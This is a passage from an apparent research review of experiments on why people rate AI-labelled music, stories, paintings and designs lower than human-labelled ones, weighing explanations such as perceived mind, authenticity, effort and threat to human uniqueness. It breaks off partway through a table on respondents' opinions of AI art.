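In Wu and Holmes's first study, 99 US adults listened to six one-minute clips of pieces by composers such as Mozart, Debussy and Schoenberg. The clips were computer renderings of the sheet music, to make it plausible that a computer had composed the pieces. After each clip, listeners said whether they had imagined a story and how engaging it was, and guessed whether a human or a computer had composed the piece. The researchers combined each guess with the listener's confidence, giving a score from −100 (certainly a computer) to 100 (certainly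 a human). Among people who imagined stories for some pieces and not others, the average was 25 when they imagined a story and −17 when they didn't.

That doesn't show that believing in a human composer helps people imagine stories. As Wu and Holmes point out, someone who has just imagined a vivid story may conclude that a human must have written the music. Or the sound of a piece may influence both answers, since atonal music may seem artificial and also make it harder to imagine a story.

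Their second study dealt with this by assigning the labels at random. They took four of the pieces, used a composing program called AIVA to make an AI counterpart to each, and played all eight clips to 300 people. While each clip played, the screen showed "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was wrong half the time. People imagined a story for 57% of the clips with a human label and 50% of those with an AI label. They also found the stories slightly more engaging under the human label, rating them 3.42 against 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. The actual composer made no significant difference.

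The label had a clear but small effect. A listener who heard 14 pieces with a human label would imagine about one more story than if the same pieces had an AI label. Wu and Holmes describe the AI-labelled experience as "devoid of the mental narratives" that music evokes, which is too strong because people still imagined a story for half of the clips. The stories may not have been very different either, since in an exploratory analysis what happened in them didn't depend on who people thought the composer was.

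The effect may also depend on how researchers present the composer. In two earlier studies, Wu and Holmes used longer descriptions, for example saying that an AI system had learned from many Impressionist piano pieces. The results were in the same direction but mostly not significant. Those studies were too small to show that short labels work better, and a detailed description may not convince people if it doesn't match what they hear.

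Wu and Holmes tested whether a missing mind explains the effect by asking listeners how much the music seemed to be trying to express something, such as an intention. This is close to perceived agency. Listeners rated pieces with an AI label lower on this measure, and the ratings strongly predicted whether they imagined a story. In the first study, beliefs about the composer no longer predicted whether listeners imagined a story once Wu and Holmes controlled for these ratings.

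This fits the idea that people imagine fewer stories because they hear less intention in the music. But listeners answered the question about intention straight after the questions about stories, and someone who has just imagined a chase through a forest will naturally say that the music seemed to be expressing something. How enjoyable, moving and intense people found the music also predicted their stories, much as nearly every measure passed the test in the writing experiments. Also, the question was about the music, not its composer. A person can feel that a slow movement expresses grief without deciding whether anybody was grieving.

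## Do ratings rise when an AI is made to seem more like a mind?

Ratings mostly don't rise when researchers try to make an AI seem more like a mind. In the largest set of experiments, the AI discount stayed about the same when an AI author was given a name, a face and a warmer introduction. A few smaller studies report gains, but none of them shows that people liked a work more because they thought its maker had more of a mind. The failures to raise ratings are also hard to interpret, because most of the descriptions barely changed how much of a mind people thought the AI had.

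### Why changing perceived mind is a stronger test

A study that only measures perceived mind can't show whether seeing a mind in the AI made people like its work or liking the work made them see a mind. Researchers can find out by changing how much mind the AI seems to have. Suppose 400 people read the same poem, labeled "by an AI system", and a random half of them first read that this system feels grief. Liking the poem can't have caused the description, and sentimental readers are equally likely to be in either half. If the half who read about the grief like the poem more, the description must have raised their ratings, unless the difference is due to chance.

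To conclude that perceived mind raised the ratings, researchers need to know that the description made readers see more mind in the AI, which they can check by asking them. The description also shouldn't change much else, such as how hard the AI seems to have worked. And some readers should see a human byline with an equally warm introduction, because a touching biography might make anybody's poem more appealing. If Ruth Calder's poem gains as much from her biography as the AI's poem gains from its own, the AI discount is unchanged.

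Researchers therefore test whether the discount changes, which statisticians call an interaction. If the discount is 0.4 points with plain descriptions and 0.1 points with warm ones, the interaction is 0.3 points. With the usual four groups, a study needs about four times as many people to detect a change in the discount as to detect a discount of the same size.

### Reading about what AI can do

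Raj, Berg and Seamans made the most thorough attempt in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. After finding that changes to the stories didn't reliably shrink the penalty, they tried to change how readers saw the AI. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Raj as saying the team "really tried at different points" to break the effect.

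In the first attempt, which they call Study 3a, 1,526 people read a short story by ChatGPT with either an AI label or a human one. Most of them first read and evaluated an article, which was about AI's impressive emotional abilities, its impressive cognitive abilities, or quantum computing. The rest went straight to the story. The table shows how appealing they found it:

| Read before the story | Human label | AI label | Discount |
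|---|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's emotional abilities | 5.51 | 5.08 | 0.43 |
| Article on AI's cognitive abilities | 5.56 | 5.08 | 0.48 |
| Article on quantum computing | 5.62 | 5.29 | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 5.58 | 5.37 | 0.21 |

The discount was largest among people who had just read praise of AI, but the differences between the four groups could easily be due to chance. The estimates are also too uncertain to rule out a benefit. Compared with the article on quantum computing, the article on emotional abilities could plausibly have shrunk the discount by up to 0.27 points or enlarged it by up to 0.49.

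The articles also changed people's views of AI only slightly. Raj and colleagues had tested them beforehand to make sure that the one on emotional abilities had some effect. In the experiment, it raised ratings of AI's emotional capabilities by 0.2 to 0.4 points compared with the article on quantum computing. In the next experiment, readers rated a human author 1.23 points above an AI author on emotional capabilities, so the article probably closed no more than a third of the gap. Readers may also have taken "emotional abilities" to mean skill at recognising other people's feelings, which is closer to agency than to experience.

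### Giving the AI a name and a face

Raj and colleagues then introduced the AI as if it were a person. In Study 3b they gave it a name and a gender. In Study 3c they added a picture and more humanising language. They made the language more human still in Study 3e and reused that version in Study 4b. In each experiment, some readers got a similar introduction to a human author, so the researchers could tell whether the discount changed.

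| Study | Readers | Discount with plain labels | Discount with humanised authors | Change in the rating of the AI's piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3b | about 900 | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| 3c | 864 | 0.15 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| 3d | 909 | 0.34 | 0.43 | −0.06 |
| 3e | 908 | 0.28 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| 4b | 1,280 | 0.44 | 0.33 | −0.05 |

(Study 3b had 1,799 readers in all, but the others saw different descriptions, including one of AI as a tool.)

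Humanising the AI never raised the rating of its piece by more than 0.02 points, and the rating fell slightly in four of the five experiments. The discount changed significantly only in Study 3c, where it grew (p = .006). Raj and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people might react against a humanlike AI entering a domain they consider human.

The result of Study 3c looks mostly like chance. About two thirds of the increase came from the human author, whose story's rating rose from 5.57 to 5.91 when the author had a name and a face. In Study 4b, which used stories on the same three topics, the human author's rating fell from 5.73 to 5.57. The plain human author in Study 3c therefore probably got an unusually low rating and the humanised one an unusually high rating. The result also failed to replicate in Studies 3d and 3e, which the researchers ran to check it.

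Each of the five experiments could reliably detect only a change of at least 0.4 points, which is more than the whole discount in most of them. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a better estimate. On average, humanising both authors enlarged the discount by 0.08 points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 0.06 to an increase of 0.23. Without Study 3c, the average change is almost exactly zero, and the largest plausible reduction is 0.15 points, a little under half of the discount. So a publisher that gives its AI author a name and a portrait shouldn't expect readers' ratings to rise much.

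Study 3c also included a small test of behaviour, in which readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. Neither the AI label nor the humanising introduction significantly affected how many did so.

### Did readers see more mind in the humanised AI?

The introductions barely changed how much readers saw the AI as having a mind. In Study 3b, readers rated the AI with a name and a gender 0.12 points lower on emotional capability than the plain AI. In Study 4b, the warmest introduction raised that rating by 0.27 points, about a fifth of the 1.31-point gap between the plain AI and the plain human author. Studies 3d and 3e didn't measure perceived mind.

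Even if a maker's mind matters as much as the mediation analyses suggest, a change this small would hardly show up in the ratings. Each extra point of emotional capability went with about 0.47 extra points of appeal, so a 0.27-point increase should add about 0.13. To detect that reliably, Study 4b would have needed roughly ten times as many readers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether perceived mind affects appreciation, and better evidence that human trappings don't persuade people that an AI has feelings.

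Researchers can change perceived mind much more by stating what an AI feels than by giving it a name and a picture. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* used such statements to describe Corion, a fictional office assistant. A name and a picture leave readers to draw their own conclusions, and most still seem to see the AI as a program.

A next experiment could introduce the AI author of a story the way those researchers introduced Corion. One group would read that the AI feels loss, another that it feels nothing, and both would then read the same story about a dying father. Readers may not believe the claim, though, since many have used chatbots and have their own views of them. If no believable description can make people see much feeling in a real AI, this approach could not raise ratings of AI work, even if a maker's mind does matter.

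### Would a machine with feelings put people off?

An AI that seems more like a mind might also frighten or disgust people, which could cancel any gain in ratings. In the Corion experiments, describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI in general as more of a threat, while describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* also cites research in which people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could only think or only feel. In another study it cites, describing a robot as autonomous made people more likely to support halting robotics research.

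Raj and colleagues looked for signs of such a reaction in several ways:

- **Eeriness.** In Study 3b, giving the author a name and a gender made the AI seem 0.18 points eerier and the human 0.16 points less eerie, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. In Study 4b, with a stronger version of the introduction, both authors seemed very slightly eerier and there was no difference between them.
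- **Threat.** In Studies 3d and 3e, the researchers asked how far readers felt that their identity was under threat. Humanising the AI didn't raise these ratings, and readers who felt more threatened liked the stories about as much as everyone else.
- **Mixed feelings.** Readers might admire a humanlike AI and dislike it at the same time. In Study 4b, they rated the good and bad qualities of each piece separately, and the researchers combined the two into a score that is highest when someone rates both strongly. The average was about 1.1 in all four groups, so neither the AI label nor the humanising introduction produced more mixed feelings.

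This is fairly good evidence that a humanlike introduction doesn't put readers off an AI's stories. It doesn't show how they would react to an AI they believed could feel, because the introductions did little to convince them that it could. The fears in the Corion experiments also concerned AI in general, and someone who supports a ban on sentient machines might still enjoy a poem written by one.

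### A sweater from an AI called Vella

Lee (2023), in *Investigating Consumer Responses to AI- versus Human-Designed Fashion Products*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Minnesota, concludes that adding human aspects to AI design softens people's negative reactions. In the relevant experiment, 289 US adults saw the same picture of a sweater and read that its designer was AI, an AI designer named Vella, a collaboration between humans and AI, or human designers. An image generator had made the picture. The ratings are out of 7:

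| Designer | Perceived experience | Perceived agency | Attitude to the sweater |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.49 | 3.60 | 4.45 |
| AI designer Vella | 1.62 | 3.32 | 4.60 |
| Human-AI collaboration | 2.84 | 3.96 | 4.41 |
| Human designers | 6.71 | 6.59 | 5.17 |

The data don't show that naming the AI Vella made people like the sweater more. Ratings differed by only 0.15 points between people who thought Vella had designed it and people who thought an unnamed AI had, which was far from significant. Lee concluded that the name helped because people liked the sweater significantly more when they thought humans had designed it than when they thought the unnamed AI had, while the difference between the humans and Vella wasn't significant. But that second difference only narrowly missed significance.

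Naming the AI Vella didn't make it seem more human. When Lee asked people to rate from 0 to 100 to what extent the design process was the work of humans, they gave 36.76 for Vella and 36.90 for the plain AI. An earlier test of the descriptions had given the same result, but Lee kept Vella in the experiment because companies name their AI agents.

People saw more experience in the collaboration than in the AI, by 1.35 points, but they liked its sweater no more. This counts only slightly against the idea that seeing more mind in a maker raises appreciation, because the 1.35 points closed about a quarter of the gap in perceived experience between AI and human designers. If liking rose in proportion to perceived experience, the sweater would have gained about 0.2 points, which Lee couldn't have detected with about 70 people per group.

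Perceived experience may also matter less for a sweater than for a poem. People buy clothes partly to keep warm, and few wonder what the designer felt. Lee's analyses pointed to agency and design skill more than to feeling.

### A painter that looks human and works alone

Tao, Gao and Yuan (2023) report in *Boundary crossing* that people think more highly of an AI painter when it both looks human and works by itself. They had 240 Chinese students read an article about an AI painting program. The article presented the program as either humanlike or not, and as either able or unable to paint independently. The humanlike version included a picture of a human figure. Each student then looked at one AI-made painting for two minutes and rated it.

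Neither looking human nor working independently had a significant effect on the ratings, but the interaction between them was significant (p = .021). Tao and colleagues conclude that an AI needs both qualities to win people over. They cite similar research in which people were more willing to let a machine make decisions only if it both looked and functioned like a person.

The interaction by itself doesn't establish that conclusion. It means that programs with both qualities or neither did better, on average, than programs with only one. People may like an independent, humanlike painter, or they may dislike a mismatch, such as a program with a human face that can't paint without help. With a sample this small, an interaction that just passes the usual significance threshold may also not replicate, and it didn't in Study 3c, which had more than three times as many people.

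A second result, on how far students accepted the AI as a real painter, is even less reliable. Tao and colleagues report a significant interaction there too, but their test statistic (F = 0.353) would normally give a p-value of about .55, not the .043 in the paper, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the AI discount, because every student knew that an AI had made the painting. Tao and colleagues didn't ask whether the AI seemed able to think or feel. Students who read about the humanlike program rated it as more humanlike, by about two points out of five, but a program can seem humanlike without seeming to have an inner life.

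Tao and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Hong and colleagues, in which people who accepted that machines can be creative rated works of art higher than people who didn't. The study compares people who already held different views, so it has the same weakness as the mediation analyses. Someone who has enjoyed a lot of AI art will probably also be more willing to call machines creative.

### Watching a robot draw

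The clearest gain in ratings came from showing people how a robot made a drawing. Neuroscience News' *Seeing Is Believing* describes two experiments by Pennanen and colleagues, with 30 and 60 participants. People rated the creativity of still-life drawings that they thought an AI-driven robot had made. They first saw only the finished drawing, then also a video of the lines appearing on the page, and finally the robot at work as well. Their ratings rose with each step.

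An artist had in fact made the drawings, and the researchers had programmed the robots to reproduce them. Everyone saw the same drawings, so better drawings can't explain the increase. The researchers also used two robots, a sleek one like an arm and a more mechanical plotter. Earlier work had suggested that a robot's shape affects how creative it seems, but here shape made no significant difference.

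Ratings may have risen for reasons other than perceived mind. Someone who watches a drawing take shape may start to see a plan behind it, but the video also shows that the drawing took time and that the robot built it up line by line instead of printing it all at once, so people may have been rewarding effort or skill. Participants also saw the three stages in order, and some may have raised their ratings because each stage gave them more to look at and they guessed that it was supposed to matter. Pennanen and colleagues measured creativity, which is not the same as being moved by a drawing.

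The finding about shape is weak evidence that a humanlike appearance makes no difference, because neither the robotic arm nor the plotter looked much like a person. With so few participants, the experiments could also have missed a modest effect.

Most importantly, the experiments did not include a human artist for comparison. Christian Guckelsberger, the senior researcher, asks whether the same thing happens when people judge other people. If it does, watching a painter at work would also raise ratings of her picture, and the AI discount might stay the same or even grow, as it did in Study 3c, where a biography helped the human author more than the AI. To find out, researchers could show people the same drawing with videos of equal length, one of a robot's arm and one of a human hand, and ask how much thought and feeling they see behind each.

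## What else could explain the lower ratings?

Readers might mark down an AI's poem because it seems insincere, because it seems to have taken no work, or because they resent a machine doing something they thought only people could do. For work by AI alone, these explanations are hard to separate from perceived mind, because the AI can seem mindless, insincere and idle at once. AI-assisted work is a better test because its maker is a person who can obviously feel. Readers still mark it down about as much as work by AI alone.

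### Authenticity

Raj, Berg and Seamans favor perceived authenticity as the explanation in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, meaning how far people see a work as the sincere expression of whoever made it. They measured it in eight of their 16 experiments. Each time, the AI label made the writing seem less authentic, and readers who found a piece more authentic also rated it higher. In the combined figures in *The authenticity penalty*, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.327 points, and authenticity accounted statistically for 0.292 of that, or about 89%. The remaining 0.034 could easily be due to chance.

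That is an impressive share, but Raj and colleagues asked readers about effort in only three experiments, and effort accounted for the lower ratings in all three. In one of them, with 2,739 readers, effort explained the lower ratings better than authenticity, and authenticity left part of the drop in creativity ratings unexplained. Readers who enjoy a story are also probably more willing to call it authentic, because the word is a compliment.

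Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity as the explanation, mainly because it accounted for the lower ratings so consistently and because it makes intuitive sense. They also found that it still predicted ratings when they controlled for every other explanation they had measured, including the author's perceived ability to feel. But authenticity would still predict ratings even if perceived mind started the whole process. Suppose readers think that an AI feels nothing, conclude that its story can't be sincere, and therefore like the story less. Authenticity is then the last step before the rating, so once we know how authentic readers found the story, knowing how much they thought its author could feel doesn't help predict their ratings.

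Whether authenticity is a rival to perceived mind or a consequence of it depends on why the work seems inauthentic. The maker may have nothing to express. A poem about grief can hardly be sincere if its author can't grieve, and in that case the missing mind lowers the rating by making the work seem inauthentic. Or the maker may have feelings that the work doesn't express. A politician may be sad at a colleague's funeral but read out a tribute by a speechwriter. The tribute may move people less once they learn who wrote it, even though the politician and the speechwriter both have minds. The forgery experiment, in which people rated an assistant's copy below the artist's own, also fits this second reason.

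People seem to react in a similar way to writers who use AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analyses 990 evaluations of writing. When readers learned that AI had played a part in a text, they generally found it less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. Ratings fell most for social and interpersonal writing, where readers have most reason to care whether the writer meant the words. In their comments, readers mentioned a loss of human sincerity, less effort by the writer, and AI being out of place in that kind of writing. These comments are about the writer's conduct and not about what an AI can feel, though people don't always know why they dislike something.

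Researchers could compare AI with a ghostwriter by showing people the same eulogy and saying that the dead man's son wrote it alone, used AI, or paid a professional writer. If readers only want someone with a mind to have written the words, they should rate the professional's version as highly as the one the son wrote alone.

### Effort

People often judge how good something is partly by how much work it took, especially when quality is hard to assess. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. Magni, Park and Chao (2023), in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, tested whether it explains the AI discount in four experiments with about 2,000 people. Participants rated creativity on a scale from 1 to 5:

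| Study | People | What they rated | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 students in Hong Kong | Australian Aboriginal paintings | 3.65 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 303 US adults | Supermarket advertising posters | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 802 adults | Ideas for startup companies | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 808 adults | Australian Aboriginal paintings | 4.27 | 3.84 |

In Studies 2 and 3, people thought that AI had put in much less effort than a human maker (d = 0.82 and d = 0.87). Magni and colleagues conclude that this perception drives the lower creativity ratings, but neither study found lower ratings. Their mediation analyses found that low perceived effort reduced creativity ratings by 0.25 to 0.29 points, so something else must have raised them by about as much. Messingschlager and Appel's art experiments present the same puzzle. In both cases, the simplest explanation is that people who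 liked the work assumed that its maker had tried harder.

#### Changing the effort

Study 4 is more informative because Magni and colleagues varied the apparent effort directly. They told participants whether a human or an AI had made each painting and whether it had taken a long or a short time, and chose both at random. The longer time raised creativity ratings by 0.10 points, while the human label raised them by 0.43. Participants rated paintings labeled as made quickly by a human 0.33 points higher than those labeled as made over a long time by an AI.

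Extra time raised the ratings of human and AI paintings equally, so the gap between them stayed the same. A marketing department that advertises how long its AI worked on a picture might get a slightly better rating, but the picture would still be rated lower than a human one that took as long.

The four studies also allow a rough estimate of how much perceived effort contributes to the gap in creativity ratings. In Study 4, the longer time raised perceived effort by 0.66 points and creativity by 0.10, or about 0.15 points of creativity per point of effort. The AI label lowered perceived effort by about 1.2 points in Studies 2 and 3. At the same rate, that would lower an AI painting's creativity rating by about 0.18 points, roughly two fifths of the gap in Study 4. The studies used different works and slightly different questions about effort, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

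People may not count hours as effort when a computer puts them in. A person who paints for ten hours gets tired and misses an evening with friends, but a computer that runs for ten hours gives up nothing. If that is how people think, they need to see a mind in the maker before they can see much effort. One question in Study 3 was whether the maker "was strongly motivated," which is close to asking whether it has a mind. Magni and colleagues ask whether people see little effort in AI because they think it lacks feelings and intentions, or because they see it as an efficient tool and forget how hard its developers worked.

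The paintings may also exaggerate the discount. Magni and colleagues note that the creative value of Aboriginal art relies strongly on authenticity, and they included authenticity in the creativity score in Study 1. A French painter's imitation might have been marked down as much as an AI's, and that would not suggest that people doubt the painter's ability to feel.

### Threat to human uniqueness

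People may mark AI art down to protect the belief that creativity belongs to humans. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues describe artistic creativity as one of the last things that people think set them apart from machines. They argue that AI art threatens this belief, and that people protect the belief by seeing less value in the art.

Their main evidence is that the discount was larger among people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative. People also found the AI-labeled works less creative, which accounted statistically for their feeling less awe.

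But the belief that only humans can be creative could lower ratings even if people don't feel threatened. If Ana holds this belief and learns that an AI made a painting, it would be inconsistent of her to call the painting highly creative. Millet and colleagues also measured people's beliefs instead of changing them, so some participants may have decided that creativity is uniquely human because they already disliked AI art.

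In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) provide some related evidence. They surveyed 201 people on how much they liked a set of images and whether they thought a human or an AI had made each one. The researchers expected more bias among people who see creativity as part of who they are and among people who are open to new experiences, a trait linked to an interest in art. Both traits were related to how people rated the images they took to be AI-made, but the effect for openness was small, with bias only about a tenth stronger in people fairly high on the trait. Low conscientiousness and high emotional stability made more difference, and neither has any obvious connection with defending humankind.

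More empathetic people showed no more bias than others, although Grassini and Koivisto had predicted they would. If viewers dislike AI art because it lacks a fellow human's feelings, we might expect it to bother empathetic people most. All these links are correlations. Participants were also guessing who had made each image, and their opinion of the image may have influenced the guess.

#### Asking readers whether they feel threatened

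In the two experiments where Raj and colleagues asked readers how threatened they felt, feeling threatened did not explain the AI discount, but authenticity did.

This counts against the threat explanation, though not conclusively. The questions were about threats to the reader's own identity, and a retired bus driver may not feel threatened by a machine that writes short stories, even if he thinks it diminishes humanity. Millet and colleagues could also reply that dismissing a story as soulless is a defence that removes the feeling of threat. But if that is right, no survey of people's feelings could count against the explanation.

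The threat explanation makes a clearer prediction about which AI systems' work people should rate lowest. An AI that seems to have a rich inner life comes closer to what people see as uniquely human than a simple program does, so people should mark its work down more. If people instead care whether the maker has a mind, they should mark its work down less. Threat is therefore a rival explanation to perceived mind, whereas authenticity and effort may partly be consequences of perceived mind. So far the evidence hasn't supported either prediction well, because making an AI author seem more human usually left the drop in ratings about the same.

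### When viewers can't trace the work to a person

*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (Dolese, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a theory but doesn't test it on new data. According to the theory, most people have informal beliefs, or "lay theories", about how art is made. They believe that an artist struggles with the material, has a flash of insight and leaves marks that show what she was trying to do. When people look at a painting, they try to trace it back to a person who went through this process. Effort is one clue they use, along with brushmarks, signs of deliberate choice and the rarity of the work. They may also feel that the artist's touch has left something of her in it.

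AI can make it harder for viewers to trace a work back to a person. According to Dolese, they may feel angry that the work breaks the rules for how art should be made, or uneasy that it looks expressive when they can't find anyone who expressed it. This can happen even if a person directed the AI throughout. Someone who spends a weekend rewriting instructions to an image generator may make hundreds of decisions, but viewers see only the final image.

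The theory differs from the idea that a maker's mind matters. In the theory, the person behind the work may have as rich a mind as anyone, but viewers can't connect that mind to the work.

Dolese predicts that ratings will fall least when people see AI as a tool, more when they see it as a collaborator, and most when they see it as working by itself. Photography is the precedent. Critics first dismissed it as mechanical, and it gained acceptance once audiences learned to see a picture's framing and timing as the photographer's choices.

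Raj and colleagues found little support for this prediction. In two experiments, calling AI a tool for people didn't prevent the drop in ratings, whether readers thought an AI tool had written the piece or a participant had written it with one.

The theory requires viewers to recognise the person's choices, and Dolese could answer that a one-line label describing AI as a tool doesn't show readers any of them. The results on editing and layouts fit the theory better, since Li and colleagues and Messer found smaller drops in ratings when people knew that a person had decided most of the wording or composition.

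#### Do experts see more of the person?

Dolese also expects people with artistic or technical expertise to mark AI-assisted work down less, because they can recognise the skill involved in directing an AI. The evidence is mixed:

- Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, and some even appreciated it, in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*.
- Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by familiarity with AI.
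- In the experiment by Li and colleagues, raters who were confident in their own writing took more off essays that ChatGPT had drafted than less confident raters did.

Perhaps experience with image generators raises ratings, because frequent users know how much work may have gone into an image. Training in painting may lower them, because painters know how much of the usual work the user skipped.

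The theory includes so many clues and emotions that it can fit most results, which makes it hard to test as a whole. Its most useful contribution is the specific claim that the value of AI-assisted work depends on how visible the person's decisions are.

### How makers see their own work

People also think less of their own work when they use AI. They know that they have feelings, so their lower opinion can't come from thinking that the maker lacks a mind.

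Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, ran three studies with 651 people in the US and UK, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. Each participant recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then answered the same questions about both. Most of the works were writing, visual art or design. These are the results of the second study, on a scale from 1 to 7:

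| | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| How authentic the maker felt | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| How much of the maker's love the work contains | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Uniqueness | 5.42 | 4.21 |
| Creativity | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |

"Authentic" here refers to how much people felt like themselves while making the work, not whether an audience would find it sincere. People also felt more guilt, shame and disgust about their AI-assisted work, but these feelings were weak, averaging below 2 out of 7.

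Carson and colleagues tested several explanations for the 1.25-point gap in authenticity. When they considered them all together, love accounted for 0.51 points, effort for 0.16 and quality for 0.05, while uniqueness and how expensive the work seemed accounted for almost none of it. About half a point remained unexplained. The third study gave a similar result for love, but effort no longer made a significant difference.

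In the second study, people rated their AI-assisted work lower in quality, but this gap disappeared when Carson and colleagues controlled for effort. The gaps in love and authenticity remained. Lower effort therefore seems to be the main reason makers think their AI-assisted work is worse, but something else seems to make them feel less attached to it.

#### Did using AI reduce the love?

The studies don't show that using AI made people love their work less, because people had chosen when to use it. Someone might write her daughter's birthday poem alone and ask a chatbot for help with a garage sale flyer. The poem would contain more love, but she would have written it alone because she already cared more about it. The works people recalled did differ somewhat. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as the work they had made alone, and 25 chose one as the work they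 had made with AI.

Participants also rated the two works one after the other, which encourages comparison. The gap in love was larger when they started by recalling the work they had made alone, but the gap in authenticity didn't depend on the order.

In their third study, Carson and colleagues tried to manipulate love directly. They asked 200 people to recall a work they had made alone. Half then read about the passion that goes into creating and described what they had felt passionate about. The other half read that creating can be routine and described the parts that hadn't excited them. Ratings of love were 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance, and ratings of authenticity were almost identical. Carson and colleagues suggest that love for one's own work is hard to dislodge. The scores were also near the top of the scale, which left the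 first group little room to score higher. The link between love and authenticity therefore remains a correlation, and "it contains love" may be little more than another way to call a work a sincere expression of oneself.

People who said AI had played a more central part in their work felt only slightly less authentic. The correlation was −.13, which explains under 2% of the variation between people. Carson and colleagues take this to mean that any use of AI makes people feel less authentic. If so, people who make things with AI resemble the readers who rated writing lower by about the same amount whether AI had helped with it or written it all.

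### What each explanation predicts when a person uses AI

The explanations make similar predictions about work by AI alone but differ about work by a person who used AI:

| Explanation | Problem with work by AI alone | Prediction for a person using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | Its maker can't feel or mean anything | A small drop, because the person can |
| Authenticity | It isn't anybody's sincere expression | Anything from a small drop to the full drop, depending on how much of the expression seems to come from the AI |
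| Effort | It took little work | A smaller drop, because the person did some of the work |
| Threat to human uniqueness | A machine did something that only humans should be able to do | A smaller drop, if people see the AI as the person's tool |
| No trace of a person | Viewers can't find a person behind it | A small drop if the person's choices are visible, otherwise a large one |

Readers in the writing experiments rated both kinds of work lower by about the same amount. The explanations based on authenticity and the missing trace fit this result most easily, but partly because they are flexible enough to have fit a small drop about as well.

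The experiment by Raj and colleagues that compared three labels among 665 readers gives slight evidence that authenticity explains the lower ratings better than perceived mind does. Controlling for authenticity removed the drop under both labels that mentioned AI. Controlling for the author's perceived emotional capabilities removed the drop for AI alone but left a marginally significant one for the person using AI (p = .10). In the larger experiment with prize-winning stories, controlling for either measure removed both drops, so the difference may be due to chance.

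Effort could also explain the equal drop if readers disapprove of a person who takes a shortcut but not of a machine that works fast. Their judgment of the writer's character would then lower their ratings of the story.

Perceived mind could explain the equal drop only if readers assumed the AI did nearly all the writing, which the vague labels allowed them to do. If so, readers who are told exactly which parts the person wrote should lower their ratings much less. The authenticity explanation predicts the same result.

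## When the maker is unknown, does liking a work lead people to assume a human mind behind it?

People are more likely to think a human made an unlabelled work if they like it, even when an AI made it. A test with thousands of people and 50 pictures shows this clearly, and smaller studies of poems and music suggest the same. It is less clear that liking a work causes this belief, because believing that a human made a work can also make people like it more. These studies asked who made the work, not how much its maker could think or feel, so they are only indirect evidence about perceived mind.

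### Fifty pictures without labels

Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024) reports on an online test in which the blog's readers judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Twenty-four were by humans, including Gauguin and Basquiat, and 26 were by AI. The blogger left out AI pictures with obvious defects such as misshapen hands. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

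After the 50 judgments, respondents named their favourite picture. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of all 11,123 respondents, 9,152 of whom had named a favourite and also judged who made it. Of these, 76.6% thought a human had made their favourite. People with other favourites thought a human had made the same pictures 54.6% of the time.

That comparison uses the same pictures but different people, and some people answer "human" more readily than others. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled for both the person and the picture. They predicted each answer from how often that person said "human" in general and how often everyone said "human" about that picture. For example, 69% of respondents thought that a human had painted *Riverside Cafe*, which was AI-made and the most popular favourite. Someone who says "human" ten percentage points more often than average would have a predicted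 chance of 79% for this picture. People said "human" about their favourites 22.1 percentage points more often than predicted.

The gap was positive for all 50 pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. Even *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture that fooled hardly anyone, fooled 22% of the people who liked it best and 9% of the others. Several simple explanations for the gap fail:

- People might love famous paintings and also know that humans made them. But the gap was just as large among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before, and about the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4).
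- People who love old paintings might call every old-looking picture human. Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human, and a gap of 19 to 20 points remained.
- Some people may have judged good art to be human as a deliberate strategy. But those who said they mainly looked for small errors, such as extra fingers, showed a gap of 23.4 points, against 23.8 for those who said they treated good or creative art as human.

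Liking a picture did not help people identify human work. AI had made 56% of their favourites, compared with 52% of the other pictures they judged. People were about 21 percentage points more accurate than usual when their favourite was human-made and about 21 points less accurate when it was AI-made.

The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a test about AI art, and the blogger picked pictures that were hard to tell apart. The gap may therefore be larger or smaller for other people and pictures. The test also made everyone wonder whether each picture was AI-made, which people don't always do. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated passages of moral reasoning, half of them by an AI, before anyone had mentioned AI. Only seven participants (2.5%) then guessed that some of the passages had a non-human author. Suspicion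 has probably grown since, but people who never think of AI will assume a human author whether or not they like a text, so liking can only make a difference once they have some doubt.

### People who dislike AI art

The blogger also asked respondents for their opinion of AI art on purely artistic grounds, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The table shows how the answers related to their favourites:

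| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Thought their AI-made favourite was human | Had an AI-made favourite and thought it was human | Extra "human" answers for favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% | 24.8 points |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% | 24.7 points |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% | 22.4 points |
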